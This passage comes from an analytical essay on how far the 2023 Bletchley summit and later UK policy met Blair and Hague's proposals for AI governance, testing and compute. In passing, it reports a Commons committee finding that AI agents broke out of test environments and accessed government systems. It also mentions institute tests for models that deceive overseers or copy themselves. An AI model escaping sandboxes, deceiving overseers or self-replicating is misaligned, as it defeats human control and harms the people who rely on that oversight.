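Some of the older plan survived in the possible penalties, which included loss of access to government contracts. This resembled the 2023 idea that a model should pass Sentinel's tests before governments could buy it. The authors also shared an objection that critics had made before Bletchley. They called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term and said they used it only for continuity. They thought the government was neglecting harms outside that category, since it had allocated £10 million to strengthen existing regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute up to the end of the decade.

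Blair may not hold every view in the paper, since TBI noted that the co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, all companies with an interest in how the law turned out, though TBI said that contributing did not mean endorsing everything. TBI's press release, *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of 'AI Bill'* (2024), was blunter than the paper. It recommended better use of existing regulators "rather than creating a new cross-cutting AI regulator", and omitted the paper's point that a frontier regulator might one day be needed.

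In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although Mökander and co-authors had cautioned against defining its role only in terms of national security. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British law. The committee also reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The 2024 judgement that the risks were limited applied to much weaker models.

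### Moving "beyond principles and frontier risks"

In February 2026 TBI published advice for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In the accompanying press release, *Low- and middle- income countries should treat AI as public infrastructure* (2026), the institute said that the debate "must move beyond principles and frontier risks". Taken alone, this sounds like a rejection of the 2023 agenda.

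The paper itself, the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), is milder. It describes Bletchley as framing the debate around safety and responsibility, and later summits as turning towards action, but does not suggest that the first was a mistake. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, wrote that frontier risks matter, but that for most countries making AI useful and inclusive is more urgent.

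Much of the difference comes from TBI's intended readers, the leaders of low- and middle-income countries, many of which lack reliable electricity, good public data and affordable computing power. By its figures, American and Chinese companies produce more than 90 per cent of frontier models. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has little to inspect, and its immediate problem may be a system that someone else built for other people. TBI gave the example of a pneumonia-detection model trained on one hospital's data that was 20 per cent less accurate on patients from elsewhere. It advised these governments to rely on regulators in each sector and build the capacity to check AI systems, rather than default to a single comprehensive AI law.

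Blair had been giving poorer countries similar advice before Bletchley. At the Chatham House event in June 2023, he said he was constantly telling their leaders not to copy the West's old systems in health and education, and to move their data into the cloud. He also predicted that India would use that year's G20 meeting to promote what its technology could do for the Global South. So the February 2026 line is mainly a change of audience. (The advice about the cloud would also suit Oracle.)

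But TBI's message to richer countries has also changed in emphasis. Blair and Hague were already more favourable to AI agents in their January 2025 plan for Britain. A year later, in the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), Blair argued that countries would keep their sovereignty if they used AI widely and negotiated ambitiously for their place in the global system. Koopman's *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (2026) reported that by September he was warning governments not to give in to a public "techlash", because slower adoption could leave their countries poorer. These statements don't withdraw the case for a public body that tests frontier models, which TBI still supported in 2024, but they suggest that Blair now worries more about governments moving too slowly than he did when he and Hague were proposing Sentinel.

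## How much of what they asked for did the summit deliver?

The summit came closest to meeting Blair and Hague's requests on shared principles and testing. It produced nothing on a treaty, bans or nuclear weapons. The comparison is slightly unfair to a two-day meeting, since the June report was a plan for several years. Two of the results, the AI Safety Institute and the money for computing, were British decisions that the government could have made without a summit.

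| Request in June 2023 | Result by 2 November 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose global principles, agreed with China | Largely met: 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration | China did not sign the Seoul declaration in 2024; Britain and the US did not sign the Paris statement in 2025 |
| A national testing laboratory (Sentinel) | Partly met: the AI Safety Institute, with a similar job but less money and no path to becoming a regulator | Now the AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year |
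| Access to models for testers, first by pledge and later perhaps by law | Pledge met: ten companies backed a voluntary testing plan | Testers get access before release, but still have no legal right to it |
| A UN framework or treaty on urgent safeguards | Not met | Britain is seeking a G20 agreement in 2027 |
| Discussion of international bans on named capabilities | No bans | No bans in the prime minister's proposed guardrails |
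| Agreement among nuclear powers on human control of the weapons | Not met | Not in the proposed guardrails |
| A UK regulator in the medium term | Not met | No frontier AI law and no regulator |
| 30,000 AI chips, and an exascale computer within a year | Partly met: £300 million for the AI Research Resource | The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing |

### Principles agreed with China

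The summit's declaration is very close to the loose, non-binding statement that Blair and Hague wanted. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. The declaration has no penalties and allows different approaches in different countries.

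Getting China to agree was the difficult part. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China. Sunak's team, like Blair and Hague, thought an agreement would mean much less without China, and nobody was sure that China would accept.

The next two summits did not repeat the achievement. Britain co-chaired the second, in Seoul in May 2024, where China did not sign the declaration. At the third, in Paris in 2025, China signed but Britain and the United States refused. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees Britain's refusal as part of a turn towards American priorities. The Paris statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, so refusing it did not mean abandoning the Bletchley Declaration, which New Zealand had joined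 in October 2024. But Blair and Hague had wanted the principles to be a foundation for firmer agreements, and by the fourth summit, in India in February 2026, the countries that mattered most had twice failed to sign the same text.

### Model access: from a pledge to a legal duty?

The June report predicted a voluntary pledge first and perhaps a legal duty later. The voluntary stage began before the summit, when leading companies promised the taskforce priority access to their systems. On the summit's second day, a smaller group widened that promise.

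The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China, which had agreed to the declaration a day earlier, or any Chinese company.

The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testers, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. They would also work towards common testing methods and, eventually, common standards. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's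 *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Ministers described the agreement on testing more firmly than its text justified. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government reported a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after release. In the summit statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They set no deadline and did not specify what a company had to hand over or what would happen if a model did badly. Testing is also a smaller commitment than handing over a model's code, which Blair and Hague had proposed, because a tester can learn a lot just by putting questions to the model.

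The plan was particularly weak for Britain because it gave each government the main role in testing models developed on its own territory, and most of the leading developers were American. Governments kept the right to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere, but British testers would still need the companies' voluntary cooperation or the US government's help to test American models.

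They did get access. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release. It later said that it had carried out several such tests, published results for four large language models from major companies and begun to implement joint testing with its American counterpart. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that his company gave the institute access when it was time for tests and that the testers started work at once. Clark had an interest in making Anthropic look cooperative, and results for four models do not show that all ten companies kept their word. But by November 2026 the practice was well established. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

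The legal duty has not followed. Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Others wanted governments to test models during training, or to make developers prove some models safe before release. Participants left all these ideas for later meetings. Three years on, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's access is under threat because it depends on companies' goodwill.

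The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This last gap is more serious than the others, because companies have given the testers access often enough for them to find problems, but a company that disagrees with the findings can still release its model.

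### Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute's work closely resembles Sentinel's first objective. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: testing advanced systems, researching how to make AI safer, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers. Its early tests would examine whether a model could deceive its overseers, copy itself or help someone acquire weapons.

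The AI Security Institute, which began as the taskforce, has had much less money than Blair and Hague thought necessary. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the need remained. The institute now puts its funding at £66 million a year, about a fifteenth of the £1 billion that Blair and Hague gave as DeepMind's annual budget. The difference is smaller in practice, because the institute also has priority use of public supercomputers, while DeepMind's budget had to cover computing.

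Blair and Hague had warned that it was better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally. The AI Safety Institute's growth suggests that they set the minimum too high. When Ian Hogarth arrived as the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher, as he recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has over 100 technical staff. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DeepMind was a poor yardstick for the testing part of Sentinel's job because DeepMind builds models, while a tester can use models that others have built. Sentinel's other task, inventing safer kinds of AI, would have cost more.

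Blair and Hague wanted a technical expert in charge, and the government only partly delivered this. Hogarth is still the chair, and the director is Henry de Zoete, previously the prime minister's AI adviser. Both are technology investors. The technical specialists, including a research director who came from Google DeepMind, are one level below them. This at least avoids having the former head of an AI laboratory at the top, judging old colleagues.

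The AI Safety Institute differed most clearly from the proposed Sentinel in its powers. The government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not certify any system as safe. The government also had no plan for it to grow into an international regulator, whereas Sentinel was meant to become one.

Countries would have joined Sentinel, but after Bletchley they built their own institutes. Britain agreed partnerships with the United States and Singapore when it launched its institute, and an international network followed in 2024. The network runs joint tests but has no inspectors like the IAEA's. According to Rachovitsa, the United States did not take part in the second and third joint exercises, and the network rejected an American and British proposal to change its name.

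The closest equivalent to Sentinel's shared research was the "State of the Science" report, which summit participants agreed to support. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded Mila, led the work, and the institute housed his secretariat. About 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, with advice from representatives of 30 countries, including China and the United States. The report was meant to summarise existing research without recommending policy.

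The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Rachovitsa argues that it has dropped its earlier language about unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare, and that it now deals only with security risks. The second claim is too strong, because the institute still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, evade control or influence people's views. The change matters more to critics who wanted safety defined broadly than it does for comparing the institute with Sentinel, which was always meant to concentrate on the most capable models.

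One of Sentinel's proposed duties was to warn governments when superintelligent abilities might be close. The institute gave a similar warning in a letter to Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Blair and Hague had also wanted Sentinel to help coordinate a slowdown, but that is not part of the institute's job.

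### No treaty, no bans, no nuclear agreement

The countries at Bletchley did not begin negotiating a UN treaty. They welcomed the work of the UN's AI advisory body, and Britain and others supported a treaty that the Council of Europe was already drafting in a separate process. That convention, the first treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Blair and Hague had proposed a narrower agreement on the most urgent dangers.

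No bans followed either, but three of the candidates for a ban on Blair and Hague's list (deception, self-copying and biological weapons) appeared in the AI Safety Institute's early plans for testing. It is much easier to agree to measure an ability than to ban it, and a ban would need a reliable test anyway. The overlap is weak evidence of the report's influence, since these were common worries among AI safety researchers.

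The declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. The chair's summary mentions military uses of AI only as a further risk that "was not the main subject of discussion", and refers to a separate summit on military AI held that February. The government had chosen an agenda about civilian frontier models, and keeping weapons off it probably made it easier for China to attend.

Britain is now trying again for a wider agreement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for good. These are closer to Blair and Hague's loose principles than to their treaty. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which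 would be firmer.

### The missing regulator

Blair and Hague had placed a British AI regulator in the medium term, so its absence in November 2023 was not a failure of the summit. But Sunak was moving away from the idea. Shortly before the meeting he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Blair and Hague had also started from this lack of understanding, but they concluded that Britain had to begin regulating while it did the research.

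In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but saw no need for them yet. Labour then won the July election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. It repeated the promise in its first legislative programme but did not fully commit to a bill in that session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere.

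More than two years after the election, the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. No public body had adequate powers to restrict or halt the release of a dangerous model. Burnham's announcement twelve days later provided neither. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. The bill he promised to pass covers cybersecurity in essential services and data centres. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services.

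### Thirty times what?

The government tripled funding for the AI Research Resource, the national pool of computing for researchers, to £300 million. techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the money would connect Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, to Dawn, a new one in Cambridge. Together they would have more than 30 times the capacity of Britain's largest existing public AI computers.

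This is a larger multiple than the tenfold increase Blair and Hague had requested, but the government was comparing the new machines with what Britain already had, whereas Blair and Hague wanted ten times what it was planning to buy. At the price implied by Anthropic's proposal to the American government, about $40,000 a chip over three years, £300 million would have paid for roughly 9,000 chips, not 30,000. The summit announcements also included no promise of the exascale computer within a year.

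Public computing has grown since then. The institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of it across the research resource and the exascale programme, five times the value of the 2023 announcement. But if the computing used for leading models kept doubling every six months, the rate Blair and Hague estimated, it grew about 64-fold in three years. Cheaper chips would make up only part of the difference.

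### Did the report influence the government?

The main evidence of influence is Sentinel's resemblance to the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests frontier models, recruits technical experts and works with other countries. Chloe Smith praised the report in June 2023 but did not endorse Sentinel, so her praise is only slight further evidence.

The dates weaken this case. When the June report came out, the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute already existed, Sunak had announced the summit, and journalists had reported his interest in a research centre like CERN.

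The February report is harder to rule out as an influence, because it came two months before the taskforce. But other people had been urging the government to do similar things. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI as early as 2018. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Before Hogarth took over the taskforce, he had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

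The taskforce and Blair and Hague's proposed laboratory moved towards safety over the same months, probably for the same reasons. The government first emphasised national capability and wide adoption, then shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety when it appointed Hogarth. Like Blair and Hague, it was responding to ChatGPT and to public warnings from leading researchers, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently.

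The government mostly did not follow the more unusual requests, which are a better test of the report's influence. Blair and Hague wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI. But according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new institute would look to work closely with the Turing, whose chief executive welcomed the plan. Ministers also did not adopt the DeepMind-sized budget, the 30,000 chips or the route to an international regulator. The report may still have helped by showing Sunak that spending on AI safety had support from both main parties, but establishing that would take evidence from the ministers and officials who made the decisions.
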